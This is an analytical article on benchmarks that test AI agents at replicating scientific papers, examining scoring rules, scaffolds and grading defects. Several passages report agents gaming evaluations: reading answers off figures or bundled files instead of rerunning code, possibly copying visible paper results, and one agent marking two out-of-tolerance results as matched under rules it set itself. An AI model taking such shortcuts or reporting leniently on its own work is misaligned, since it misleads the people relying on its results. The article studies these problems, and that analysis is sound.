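In one task, the agent simulates a set of eight antennas for a smartphone. GPT-6 Astra scored 43.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 41.3%. Both ran the simulator properly and matched several of the paper's secondary results, such as how well the antennas are isolated from one another. Neither reproduced the central result, about how efficiently power passes into four of the antennas instead of reflecting back. GPT-6 Astra had also defined a critical length as a parameter but not used it in the antenna model. Unit tests of single functions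 would probably miss a mistake like this, because every function could work as intended while the antenna had the wrong shape.

Longer attempts didn't generally produce better results. Across the ten combinations, the number of steps an agent took had a weak, slightly negative correlation with its partial score (−0.14). On the antenna task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 1,024 steps and scored 15.3%, while GPT-6 Astra took 187. Wu and colleagues suggest that early decisions matter more than persistence, since extra steps don't help much if the agent is refining the wrong model. This fits the Faraday results, though a correlation across ten agents can't establish the cause.

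Scores also varied a lot by field. The ten combinations averaged 84.3% on computational materials science and 34.1% on radio-frequency filters and related surfaces. The materials average covers only four tasks and the filter average five, so both reflect the particular papers as much as the fields.

### Agents that set their own targets

Hans and Bilionis report the best results of the four studies. Their agent was GPT-5.4 in the Codex scaffold, with a set of instructions and tools called Paper-replication. It made three separate attempts at each of four papers and completed all 12. In total, it recorded 158 targets and marked every one as matched.

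Paper-replication starts by having the agent go through the paper and list every computational claim as a target. For the bird paper, the list might include the main table, a training curve and a statement that the new loss is more stable. The agent then works on one target at a time. To mark a target as matched, it needs a bundle of evidence,

E = (ŷ, R, P, C, G),

where ŷ is the result it produced, R is the record of the run, P links the result to the code, settings and passages of the paper behind it, C compares the result with the paper's, and G records where the result appears in the agent's final report.

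The agent must also write the rule for accepting each result before judging the output. A rule can set a numerical tolerance, compare the shapes of two distributions, require a pattern such as one curve staying above another, or call for a visual comparison. A separate program checks that the evidence is complete and that the agent hasn't copied a figure from the paper. It marks the replication as complete only when every target is matched. If the agent stops early, as the first PaperBench agents often did, it receives a prepared prompt to reopen its files and continue.

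This design gives the agent a lot of control over what counts as success. On one paper, the agent listed 8 targets in two attempts and 25 in the third, mainly because it split one figure into its panels. Matching every target therefore means something different from one attempt to another. The agent's rules for what kind of evidence it required also varied. On the paper where they varied most, its three attempts used the same type of rule for only five of 11 claims.

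Hans and Bilionis separately checked the numerical results against fixed error limits based on the accuracy reported in the papers. They checked 13 numbers in each of three attempts, and 37 of the 39 results were within the limits. The other two had errors of 4.8% against a limit of 1% and 16.4% against a limit of 10%. The agent had marked both as matched under its own rules.

The limits involve some judgement. For a paper on recovering the coefficients of physical equations from data, Hans and Bilionis allowed errors of up to 10%, although the paper reports errors below 5% when the data contain no noise. With a 5% limit, at least one more result would have failed, because one noise-free attempt had an error of 7.3%. The other two attempts got the same coefficient to within 0.14% and 0.014%, so the accuracy of one attempt is a poor guide to that of the next. Hans and Bilionis estimate that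 a new attempt to reproduce one of this paper's numbers would have a 90% chance of falling within the 10% limit.

These are still strong results for an agent that had no access to the authors' code, but the choice of papers probably helped. Three of the four date from 2016 or 2017 and introduced methods that many researchers have since used, so GPT-5.4 has very likely seen other people's versions of them in training. In Replica, every agent scored lower on newer papers. Falck and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen less about recent work and because recent experiments need more computing. Both reasons would make the papers that Hans and Bilionis chose easier than a typical paper of 2026.

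Hans and Bilionis also didn't run the agent without Paper-replication, so their results don't show how much the workflow contributed. They report that agents working from an ordinary prompt often reproduce only part of a paper or lose track of what to do next, but they didn't measure how often. The workflow's contribution would be clear if GPT-5.4 attempted the same four papers with and without it, and all attempts were graded against the same fixed list of targets.

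## How scoring rules change the score of the same work

Two evaluators can agree on which parts of a submission are right and still give it very different scores, because they combine those judgments differently. SciCode's main-problem score gives credit only for a complete solution, while PaperBench's score is a weighted average over a rubric. Part of the gap between scores on short and long tasks can come from these scoring rules alone.

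### One submission, four scores

Suppose an agent writes the program for the imaginary bird paper in ten parts and gets six right. The rubric's designer cares most about the new loss and gives it 8 of the 20 points.

| Part of the program | Lines of code | Rubric weight | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the photographs | 40 | 1 | Yes |
| Split species into training and test sets | 20 | 1 | Yes |
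| Define the network | 30 | 2 | Yes |
| New loss | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| First older loss | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| Second older loss | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| Third older loss | 30 | 1 | No |
| Pick the triples | 30 | 1 | No |
| Training loop | 80 | 2 | No |
| Measure accuracy | 40 | 2 | No |

Let cᵢ be 1 if part i is correct and 0 if it isn't. Three of the four rules are weighted averages, Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ, and differ only in the weights wᵢ. All-or-nothing scoring multiplies the cᵢ values, so one incorrect part makes the whole score zero.

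| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of parts | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Weighted rubric | 14 of 20 points | 70% |
| Lines of code | 120 of 300 lines | 40% |
| All-or-nothing | At least one part is wrong | 0% |

The same program therefore scores anywhere from 0% to 70%. The rubric score also depends on who sets the weights. If a designer gave the new loss 2 points, and the training loop and the accuracy measurement 5 each, the program would score 40%. The rules also differ in which repairs they reward. Fixing only the training loop would raise the line score from 40% to 67% and the share of parts from 60% to 70%, but leave the all-or-nothing score unchanged.

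Real benchmarks use all these rules. *ResearchCodeBench* (2025) weights each answer by its lines of code when calculating the success rate, according to its project page, and its abstract states that even the best models correctly implement less than 40% "of the code". Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37.3% is therefore almost certainly a share of lines. If models do better on short functions than on long ones, their share of tasks solved would be higher.

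On PaperBench, o1's best 12-hour score was 24.4%. Under all-or-nothing scoring it would have been zero, because each of the 20 rubrics Starace and colleagues wrote has at least four requirements about matching results, and o1 scored 0.0% on those. Newer agents show a similar gap. On PaperBenchX, GPT-6 Astra earned 59.1% of the available credit but reached the benchmark's threshold for a full reproduction on only 14.0% of tasks.

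The better scoring rule depends on the purpose. All-or-nothing scoring suits someone who needs a working replication, because a program with a broken training loop is of little use to them. It is almost useless for tracking progress in weak systems, which would all score zero.

### How all-or-nothing scores fall with length

Suppose a task has k parts, and a system gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others. Its average partial credit is p, however long the task is. The probability that it gets every part right is

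P(all correct) = pᵏ.

| Chance of getting each part right | All of 3 parts | All of 10 parts | All of 15 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21.6% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 10.7% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 34.9% | 20.6% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 59.9% | 46.3% |
| 99% | 97.0% | 90.4% | 86.0% |

The left-hand column also shows the partial credit each system would earn on average. The gap between partial credit and all-or-nothing credit, p − pᵏ, is largest when kpᵏ⁻¹ = 1. For three parts, the largest gap is 38 points, at p = 58%. For ten parts, it is 70 points, at p = 77%. A system with the same skill at all ten parts could therefore score 77% on a benchmark that gives partial credit and 8% on one that requires every part to be correct.

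The two rules also measure progress differently. When p rises from 80% to 90% on a ten-part task, partial credit rises by 10 points and the all-or-nothing score by 24. A rise from 30% to 60% doubles partial credit but leaves the all-or-nothing score below 1%. A chart of all-or-nothing scores can therefore look flat for years and then climb steeply, even when the underlying skill improves steadily.

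Grading errors compound in the same way. If a benchmark's tests wrongly rejected 5% of correct functions, a perfect system would score 95% on single functions but only 46.3% on 15-part problems, the longest in SciCode.

The formula assumes that the parts succeed or fail independently. Without that assumption, if a system gets each part right with probability p, the chance that it gets all k right can be as high as p, when it succeeds or fails on all the parts together. It can be as low as 1 − k(1 − p), or zero if that number is negative, when each failure falls on a different attempt. With p = 90% and ten parts, the range is 0% to 90%, and independence gives 34.9%. Benchmark results show where real systems fall in this range.

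### The formula on SciCode

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.0% of SciCode's subproblems in the standard setup, and the median main problem has three subproblems. If successes were independent, the model would solve all three 1.8% of the time (0.26³), but it solved 4.6% of the main problems. The table gives the same comparison for other models, using results from Tian and colleagues and, for o1-preview, SciCode's public leaderboard. The numbers in brackets are main problems out of 65.

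| Model and setup | Subproblems solved | Three independent successes | Main problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard | 25.0% | 1.6% (1.0) | 1.5% (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, standard | 26.0% | 1.8% (1.1) | 4.6% (3) |
| o1-preview, standard | 28.5% | 2.3% (1.5) | 7.7% (5) |
| GPT-4o, with background | 35.4% | 4.4% (2.9) | 9.2% (6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with background | 35.4% | 4.4% (2.9) | 12.3% (8) |

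In the setup with background text, all ten models that Tian and colleagues tested beat the prediction. Together they solved 40 main problems, compared with about 16 predicted by the formula. The direction is clear, although the ten results aren't independent because the models attempted the same problems.

One reason is that the main problems vary in length. If each step has a 26% chance of success, a two-step problem has a 6.8% chance and a four-step problem has a 0.5% chance. Their average is 3.6%, about twice the chance for a three-step problem, because removing a step raises the chance of success more than adding one lowers it.

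The other reason is that successes cluster in easy problems. Suppose a model gets 60% of the steps right in the easiest fifth of the main problems and 17.5% in the rest. Its average is still 26%, but it would complete 21.6% of the easy three-step problems and 0.5% of the hard ones, or 4.7% overall, almost exactly Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. These proportions are invented, and other mixtures would fit as well, but they show that moderate clustering is enough to produce such a score.

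In the standard setup, a wrong first function can make the second and third fail too, which probably adds to the clustering of failures. This lowers the subproblem score, but the extra failures fall in main problems that the model had already failed. For a given subproblem score, more main problems therefore have every step correct.

These comparisons are uncertain because they rest on so few solved problems. If a model solved three of 65, its long-run success rate on similar problems could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's true rate were 1.8%, it would still solve three or more about 11% of the time. Its eight successes with background text are better evidence, since at the predicted rate it would solve that many only about 1% of the time. On HAL, the Princeton leaderboard, one configuration of Claude Opus 4.1 solved four problems in one of its two runs and five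 in the other.

The choice of scoring rule can also reverse a ranking. SciCode's public leaderboard ranks models by the number of main problems they solve, so DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which solved two, is above GPT-4o, which solved one. GPT-4o would rank higher by subproblems, since it solved 25.0% of them and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 21.2%, a difference of about 11 subproblems.

The newest scores differ by much more. The best result from Berkeley Lab is 26.2%, or 17 main problems, by Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. In October 2026, Price Per Token, a site that republishes Artificial Analysis' subproblem scores, listed Claude Fable 5.1 at the top with 63.1%. The 37-point difference doesn't measure how much models improved between February and October, because one score counts main problems and the other counts subproblems. A model with an independent 63.1% chance of solving each subproblem would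 complete about 25.1% (63.1% cubed) of the three-step main problems. The newer model may well be better, since the clustering in SciCode would probably raise its main-problem score above 25.1%.

### The formula on AutoExperiment

AutoExperiment removes functions from working programs. It allows a more direct check because the same models attempted tasks with one and two functions missing. If success on one function were independent of success on the other, the pass rate for two would be the square of the rate for one. Kim and colleagues tested 94 two-function tasks, and the numbers in brackets are tasks out of that total.

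| Model | One function missing | One-function rate squared | Two functions missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 13.3% (12.5) | 9.6% (9) |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 12.5% (11.7) | 8.5% (8) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 10.1% (9.5) | 9.6% (9) |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 7.3% (6.9) | 2.1% (2) |

Squaring the pass rate explains 79% to 98% of the fall across the four models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass rate dropped by 26.9 points, and it would have dropped by 23.2 if its results on the two functions were independent. The unexplained part of the fall is half a task for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three to five tasks for each of the others.

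Chance could explain much of that shortfall. If the squared rates were exactly right, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would do this badly or worse 18% of the time and GPT-4o 16% of the time, but GPT-4o mini only about 3% of the time. The predictions are also uncertain because the one-function rates come from only 85 tasks.

AutoExperiment's results also differ from the prediction in the opposite direction from SciCode's, which is surprising because difficulty clearly clusters in AutoExperiment too. GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the one-function tasks with one attempt and 48.2% when only one of five attempts had to pass. If every task had been equally hard, at least one of the five attempts would have passed 88.7% of the time (1 − 0.647⁵). Some functions must therefore have been much easier for GPT-4o than others.

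The difference probably comes from how the functions are grouped. The steps of a SciCode problem share a subject, so easy steps tend to occur together. Kim and colleagues picked their two-function tasks at random from all possible pairs within each paper, so an easy function often has a hard partner, which makes the task hard. Clustering raises the score on these tasks only if the easy functions are in the same paper.

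The effect of scoring pairs of functions instead of single functions depends on which functions a model can solve, and pass rates don't show this. Suppose Claude 3.7 Sonnet always solved the same 31 of the 85 functions and no others, for a one-function score of 36.5%, and passed a pair whenever it could solve both functions. The four papers have 23, 33, 14 and 15 removable functions, which make 977 pairs within papers. If the 31 functions were divided as equally as possible among the papers, the model would pass 105 pairs, or 10.7%. If all 31 were in the largest paper, it would pass 465, or 47.6%. The observed 9.6% is just below this range. The longer task could therefore add almost no difficulty, if the solvable functions are spread evenly, or a lot, if they are clustered in a few papers.

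Several things could have pushed the scores below the prediction:

- **Shared limits.** Agents had no extra steps for the second function, and they needed steps for repairs, since 69.4% of their first attempts crashed.
- **Fewer clues.** Each missing function may have contained information about the other.
- **A different mix of papers.** The largest paper has 39% of the functions but 54% of the pairs, so it affects the two-function score more. If its functions were harder than average, the score would fall.
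- **Weakness on longer work.** The agent may have lost track of one function while it worked on the other.

The larger number of results to match is a less likely cause than it seems. One-function tasks have 6.08 results to match on average and two-function tasks have 8.69, but squaring the one-function rate already allows for two full sets, or 12.16 results. Squaring also counts twice the risk that an agent fails to run the experiment or report its results properly, though a two-function task carries that risk only once. Both effects make the prediction, if anything, slightly too low.

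These data can't separate the causes, because each model has only one pass rate for two-function tasks, and that rate reflects all of the causes plus an unknown gain from clustering. Many combinations of these effects would produce nine passes out of 94.

### Evidence that would show a missing skill

A system can score lower on a longer task without lacking any skill the task needs. The scoring rule may be stricter, and even under the same rule, a system that makes occasional mistakes will complete fewer long tasks than short ones. A lower score is evidence of a missing skill only if the drop is larger than expected from the system's results on the separate parts.

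For AutoExperiment, an evaluator could run each of the 85 functions alone five times and each of the 94 pairs five times, doubling the limits for pairs. The predicted pass rate for a pair would then be the product of its two functions' pass rates instead of the square of an average. If an agent solved one function 80% of the time and the other 60% of the time, it should solve the pair about 48% of the time. If it solved the pair only 20% of the time, and similar shortfalls appeared across many pairs, that would show that combining functions adds difficulty. At Kim and colleagues' limit of $1 per function, the experiment would cost at most $1,365 in usage for each model tested.

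The evaluator would still have to find out what causes the lower pass rate. Giving the agent a correct version of the first function after it has written its own would show whether early mistakes were ruining later work. SciCode does this with gold solutions for earlier steps. Leaving the second function in the program while the agent writes the first, then asking for the second in the same session, would restore the clues without shortening the work. If the pass rate stayed low in both versions, the evaluator would next read the agent's logs, as PaperBench did for its first agents.

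## Why scores from different benchmarks cannot be read side by side

The best early scores on SciCode, PaperBench and ResearchCodeBench make a tempting table:

| Benchmark | What the system does | Best early score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode, main problems | Writes every function of a scientific problem | 4.6% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| PaperBench | Replicates a whole machine learning paper | 21.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) |
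| ResearchCodeBench | Fills gaps in a working machine learning program | 37.3% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

We can't tell from the table whether single pieces are harder than whole papers, because the models differ as well as the tasks. Even the two Claude entries are different versions, from June and October 2024. Single pieces appear harder in the top two rows and easier in the bottom two.

Experts also draw conclusions by comparing scores from different benchmarks. Kong and colleagues, for example, write that research code "lags far behind pattern-matching benchmarks". The scores alone can't establish this, though it may well be true.

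### The same two models on three benchmarks

Comparing one model with itself removes one of the differences. Researchers have tested both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SciCode, AutoExperiment and PaperBench:

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| SciCode, subproblems, standard setup | 25.0% | 26.0% |
| SciCode, main problems, standard setup | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| AutoExperiment, one function missing | 35.3% | 31.8% |
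| AutoExperiment, two functions missing | 8.5% | 9.6% |
| PaperBench, BasicAgent scaffold | 4.1% | 21.0% |

Whether GPT-4o appears to do worse on larger tasks depends on which smaller task you use for comparison. Its PaperBench score is about a sixth of its score on SciCode subproblems, but nearly three times its score on SciCode main problems, even though writing three functions for a main problem is far less work than replicating a paper.

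Claude and GPT-4o also compare differently on each test. Claude solved about three more of SciCode's 288 subproblems than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o passed three more of AutoExperiment's 85 one-function tasks. On PaperBench, Claude scored about five times as high as GPT-4o. Claude may have been much better at long projects, which a test of single functions would not measure.

The two papers tested different versions of these models, though. Tian and colleagues published their SciCode results in July 2024, before the release of either version that Starace and colleagues tested on PaperBench. The scaffolds also differed, since the models answered prompts in SciCode but worked in PaperBench as agents that could stop at any time. Claude was the only model that didn't often stop early. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop early and changed the prompts, Claude's score fell below o1's,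 but they didn't run GPT-4o in that scaffold. The fivefold gap could therefore come from newer training, greater persistence or better research skills.

### Twelve agents on the same 30 papers

*SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the model from that of the scaffold by running four models in three scaffolds on the same 30 machine learning papers from 2025. Each agent wrote code for the whole paper. An LLM judge, GPT-5.5, compared that code with 1,491 claims from the papers, such as a learning rate, a formula or the order of two training stages. It scored each claim 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 without running the code.

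BasicAgent is a simple loop modelled on the PaperBench scaffold of the same name. PaperCoder works in a fixed order: it plans, analyses the paper and then writes the code. OpenHands runs its code and repairs what breaks. The average scores were:

| Model | BasicAgent | PaperCoder | OpenHands | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.272 | 0.301 | 0.277 | 0.283 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.268 | 0.241 | 0.282 | 0.263 |
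| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.150 | 0.256 | 0.243 | 0.217 |
| GPT-4o | 0.081 | 0.197 | 0.082 | 0.120 |
| Average | 0.193 | 0.249 | 0.221 | 0.221 |

The choice of model affected scores more than the choice of scaffold, with an average gap of 0.163 between the best and worst models and 0.056 between the best and worst scaffolds. But scaffolds helped some models far more than others. PaperCoder more than doubled GPT-4o's score and slightly lowered DeepSeek's. Claude's score was 3.4 times GPT-4o's with BasicAgent and only 1.5 times with PaperCoder. This Claude model is much newer than the one in PaperBench, but a different scaffold might have considerably shrunk the fivefold gap there too.

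In *SA-Bench*, agents averaged 0.290 on numerical settings, 0.244 on formulas and algorithm steps, 0.190 on the order of steps and 0.160 on experimental protocols, meaning the datasets, baselines and measurements. Hu and colleagues attribute the differences to size, since a setting is one value to copy while a protocol involves many decisions that all have to be right. They claim that the ranking of these four scores was the same for all 12 agents, but GPT-4o with BasicAgent scored 0.047 on settings and 0.121 on formulas. All 12 agents did score higher on formulas than on protocols. Because the papers, agents and judge were the same, this is better evidence than any gap between two benchmarks that larger pieces are harder. Papers may also describe protocols less clearly than formulas, so size may not be the whole explanation.

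These scores are given without running the code, so a faithful program that crashes can still score well. Automatic rules gave 30% to 40% of claims a zero before the judge saw them, for example when none of a claim's keywords appeared in the code. In a check of 200 scores, the judge matched a human reviewer about 87% of the time.

### What else differs between the benchmarks

Grading has had the largest measured effect. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) audited SciCode's 65 test problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which made the tests reject correct solutions. It repaired 63 problems and dropped one whose description doesn't determine a unique answer.

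One defect involved Householder QR, a standard method for splitting a matrix into two factors. The method sets the entries below the diagonal to zero, one column at a time. The last column has no entries left to zero, so a programmer can apply the final step or skip it. Applying it only flips some signs, and the two factors still multiply to the original matrix. The problem description didn't specify whether to apply the step, but the test accepted only one of the two choices.

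The team ran 12 models on the original and corrected versions under the same conditions. Scores rose from 45–60% to 84–98% on subproblems and from 9–27% to 69–92% on main problems. Some of this gain comes from clearer questions, because many corrections specify which convention to follow. For four of the models, the team traced all 164 newly passed subproblems to specific corrections.

The 4.6% at the top of the first table comes from the uncorrected benchmark, so it probably understates what Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do. The understatement may be smaller than for 2026 models, because a weaker model fails more steps through its own mistakes. PaperBench uses a model as the judge instead of numerical tests, and its scores depend on which model that is. When compared with human graders, o3-mini had an F1 score of 0.83 and GPT-4o had 0.73.

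Even when the grader is right, a score depends on how the benchmark weights each part of the work. With PaperCoder, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.470 on numerical settings and 0.209 on protocols. The same code would score much higher on a benchmark that gave most of the weight to settings than on one that gave most of it to protocols. Choosing between all-or-nothing scoring and partial credit can change the result even more.

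The benchmarks also cover different fields. SciCode tests natural science, while the other two test machine learning. On the corrected SciCode, GPT-5.5 solved 90.6% of the main problems with the scientists' background text and 65.6% without it. In one problem, light bounces straight back off a layered material and transfers twice its own momentum, but models without the background text used the wrong value. In another, the description gives an unusual version of an equation, and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 replaced it with the textbook version. A model could therefore score lower on SciCode than on a machine learning benchmark because it knows less physics.

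Within machine learning, the area of research seems to affect scores less than the choice of agent does. In *SA-Bench*, the average scores for five areas were within 0.030 of one another, while the best and worst agents were 0.219 apart.

Benchmarks also give agents different materials, and the most important difference may be whether agents can see the results they are meant to reproduce. *ReplicationBench* (2025), a test of replicating astrophysics papers, uses copies in which a language model has masked the numbers the agent must find. Its designers also ran the agents on unmasked papers, and they warn that those scores measure a tendency to cheat instead of ability. Kim and colleagues removed all numerical results from the papers in AutoExperiment. PaperBench leaves the results visible, so its agents, unlike those on AutoExperiment, can check their own results against the paper's. It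 relies on a clean rerun to catch copying.

The scaffold can change a score by more than the gap between two generations of models. On a corrected version of CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort reproduced 94.9% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 51.3% in CORE-Agent. The model read the answer off an image of a figure in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex. CORE-Agent also led models to rewrite broken code more often instead of repairing it. Across all the scaffolds tested, repairs succeeded 95.2% of the time and rewrites 67.8%. In AutoExperiment, GPT-4o also did much better when it could run and debug its code.

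Benchmarks also differ in their limits on time and money. AutoExperiment allows $1 and 30 minutes per attempt, while one 12-hour attempt by o1 at a PaperBench paper cost about $400. Spending more doesn't always help much. On HAL, the Princeton leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 solved five SciCode problems for $625.13, and GPT-4.1 solved four for $2.82. A limit can also cause a correct answer to be scored as a failure. In one CORE-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.6 found an obscure bug, fixed it and computed the right number, but the 45-minute limit expired before the system collected the answer.

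Contamination probably affects each benchmark differently, because PaperBench's papers mostly have public code and SciCode's source scripts were mostly private. The models of 2026 probably hadn't memorised SciCode's reference solutions, because they failed many of the tests that the audit found faulty. A model that recited those solutions would have reproduced their unstated conventions and passed. But models may well have seen the original programs for PaperBench and AutoExperiment.

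### One name, several tests

GPT-5.6 Sol has at least five SciCode scores. Artificial Analysis listed the model at 56% of subproblems in July 2026. *SciCode-Verified* reports 58.2% of subproblems and 23.4% of main problems on the original benchmark, and 98.3% and 92.2% on the corrected one. A SciCode score given for the model without the benchmark version, the setup and the unit of counting could be any of these, from 23.4% to 98.3%.

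PaperBench has split into even more versions. These four tests all use its papers and rubrics:

| Test | Papers | What the judge graded | Time allowed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original, by Starace and colleagues | 20 | Code, execution and results | 12 hours | o3-mini |
| Code-Dev in *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* | 5 | Code | 1 hour in two of three scaffolds | o3-mini |
| The pilot for *SA-Bench* | 5 | Code | 15 minutes | GPT-4o |
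| Three papers in *AgentTime* | 3 | Code, execution and results | Requests of up to 3.3 hours | GPT-6 Luna |

In *What Makes AI Research Replicable?*, a study from October 2025, o3-mini scored 17.9% with BasicAgent, 24.6% with IterativeAgent and 42.3% with PaperCoder. On the original PaperBench, by Starace and colleagues, it had scored 2.6% with BasicAgent and 8.5% with IterativeAgent. The model was the same, but the later study graded only the code, used five papers and kept the best of three attempts, whereas the original averaged three attempts.

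Keeping the best of several attempts raises the score a lot when results vary. On one PaperBench paper, o3-mini's three scores ranged from 14.4% to 68.0% and averaged 45.5%. The abstract of the 2025 study describes its main gain, from 42.3% to 53.2%, as a result on PaperBench, so readers could easily compare it with the original 21.0%.

Differences like these can make a newer model look worse than an older one. On one of the papers, which is about estimating a simulator's hidden settings, o3-mini with BasicAgent scored 18.2% in the October 2025 study, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model more than a year newer, scored 11.7% in the *SA-Bench* pilot. Claude had one attempt, used all 80 permitted steps in about eight minutes, and was graded by a different judge.

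Benchmarks with similar names can also contain different tasks. Snorkel AI (2026), a data company, offers PaperBench+, a set of new replication tasks that it describes as harder. PaperBenchX, which includes research on antennas and materials, has its own papers and rubrics. A score on either can't be read as a score on PaperBench.

### What a near-perfect score establishes

Once scores approached 100% on CORE-Bench, where agents rerun a paper's released code, Nadgir and colleagues read the agents' logs to find out what the scores meant. At the hardest level, they found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20. The errors included wrong reference answers and impossible tasks. The shortcuts let an agent read the answer from a file that came with the code instead of rerunning the code. Weaker agents had seldom got far enough to expose these problems.

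The team corrected the tasks and added new ones, for a total of 39. Accuracy stayed near 100%, with Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent solving all 39 and several versions of GPT-5.4 solving 38. The team also wrote 19 tasks from physics, engineering, economics and computer science, and 12 agents running in Codex solved between 84.2% and 100% of them.

This is good evidence that the best agents can usually rerun released code, including in fields outside the original test. It can't establish which of them is best, because the 95% confidence interval for a score of 38 out of 39 runs from 86.8% to 99.5%, too wide for a difference of one or two tasks to be meaningful. It also doesn't show that these agents could write the code themselves, since the benchmark always supplies it.

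Agents with the same accuracy could differ in which tasks they solved and how much they cost. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, another scaffold, but the two versions got different results on 12 of the 39 tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex matched the accuracy of GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort and cost about 60% less. When Nadgir and colleagues asked five of the agents for their confidence, the average was 32.1%, although the agents were right 93% of the time. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

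The team also ran a small randomised study of whether these agents help people. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, using GPT-5.4 in some sessions and no AI tools in others. Unaided sessions took 2.11 times as long. Five of the 25 unaided sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the aided ones did, so the real speedup may be larger. In 19 of the 25 aided sessions, the agent did the work without help. However, the participants were the researchers running the study. They also had no independently verified answers to check the results against, so the study supports a claim about speed but not about accuracy.

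SciCode's scores also stopped rising, at about 60% of subproblems, but *SciCode-Verified* concluded that faulty tests were holding them down. Scores can therefore level off because agents have mastered the task, because the tests are broken or because progress has stopped. Someone has to read the logs or check the tests to find out which.

### Ways of putting benchmarks on one scale

Researchers still need to compare results across benchmarks, if only to follow progress when one is no longer useful. The simplest method is to compare rankings instead of scores. Rankings don't depend on the units, so they can agree across two benchmarks even if only one gives partial credit.

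Comparing how models rank works when the gaps between their scores are large. GPT-4o, for example, came last with every scaffold in *SA-Bench*. It fails when the scores are close, even within one benchmark. Seed 2.1 Pro ranked first on SciCode's original main problems and sixth on the corrected ones. Across all 12 models, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.3, where 1 would mean an identical order. The same two models came last on both versions, and without them the correlation is about −0.2. Ten models solved between 11 and 17 of the 64 original problems, mostly in single runs, so their scores were too close to rank them.

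An index combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index of this kind. The index uses a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's ability. Because some models have been tested on several benchmarks, the method can link those benchmarks and estimate the ability of a model that wasn't tested on all of them.

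The formula assumes that one kind of ability explains all the scores, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how that can fail. Their SciCode subproblem scores, 25.0% and 26.0%, imply almost the same ability, but their PaperBench scores, 4.1% and 21.0%, imply very different abilities. To fit both pairs, PaperBench would need a slope about 35 times as steep as SciCode's. With dozens of models and benchmarks, such mismatches partly average out, so an index is useful for following overall progress. It is much less useful for questions about scope, because averaging removes the differences between narrow and broad tasks.

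Errors in a benchmark also affect any index that includes it. SciCode is one of the ten tests in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. If all ten counted equally, gains like those in *SciCode-Verified* would add about four points to GPT-5.6 Sol's index score and about three to Kimi K3's. That would change the gap between them by about one point, which matters when leading models are only a few points apart. In an index like Epoch AI's, the faulty tests would make SciCode look like a hard benchmark.

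Human working time is a more meaningful scale because everyone knows how long an hour is. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures or estimates how long skilled people need for each task. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. In principle, a SciCode function and a PaperBench paper could both go on this scale.

PaperBench is hard to place on a scale of how long tasks take people. The best human attempts at three papers had earned 41.4% after 48 hours, so nobody knows how long a full replication takes. An evaluator would first have to choose a passing score, and a lower one would make the same paper a shorter task. The people on PaperBench could also use AI assistants, while those in the unaided sessions of the CORE-Bench study couldn't, so their hours aren't directly comparable.

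Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model. On PaperBench, o1's early lead over humans may have come from writing code quickly and not needing hours to read the paper. A physicist who knows how momentum transfers in backscattering would need only seconds for a step that a model might fail every time. Human time works best as a summary of many similar tasks, so it would be less reliable for a mix of physics functions and machine learning papers.

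HAL and *SA-Bench* both use a shared scaffold, which removes one difference between evaluations and makes comparisons between models much fairer. But the shared scaffold may suit one model better than another. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every CORE-Bench task in CORE-Agent, while GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved about half. In OpenCode, GPT-5.4 at high effort solved 33 tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 32. Someone who saw only the CORE-Agent results would have concluded that Opus was far better at rerunning code.

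Running every model in several scaffolds is safer than using just one, and it shows how much each model's score depends on the scaffold. When Nadgir and colleagues counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in any scaffold they had tried, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 both reached 100%. That number is too generous for predicting performance, since a user wouldn't know in advance which scaffold to pick. But GPT-5.4 solved each of the 39 tasks in at least one scaffold, so its 51.3% in CORE-Agent came from how the model and that scaffold worked together.
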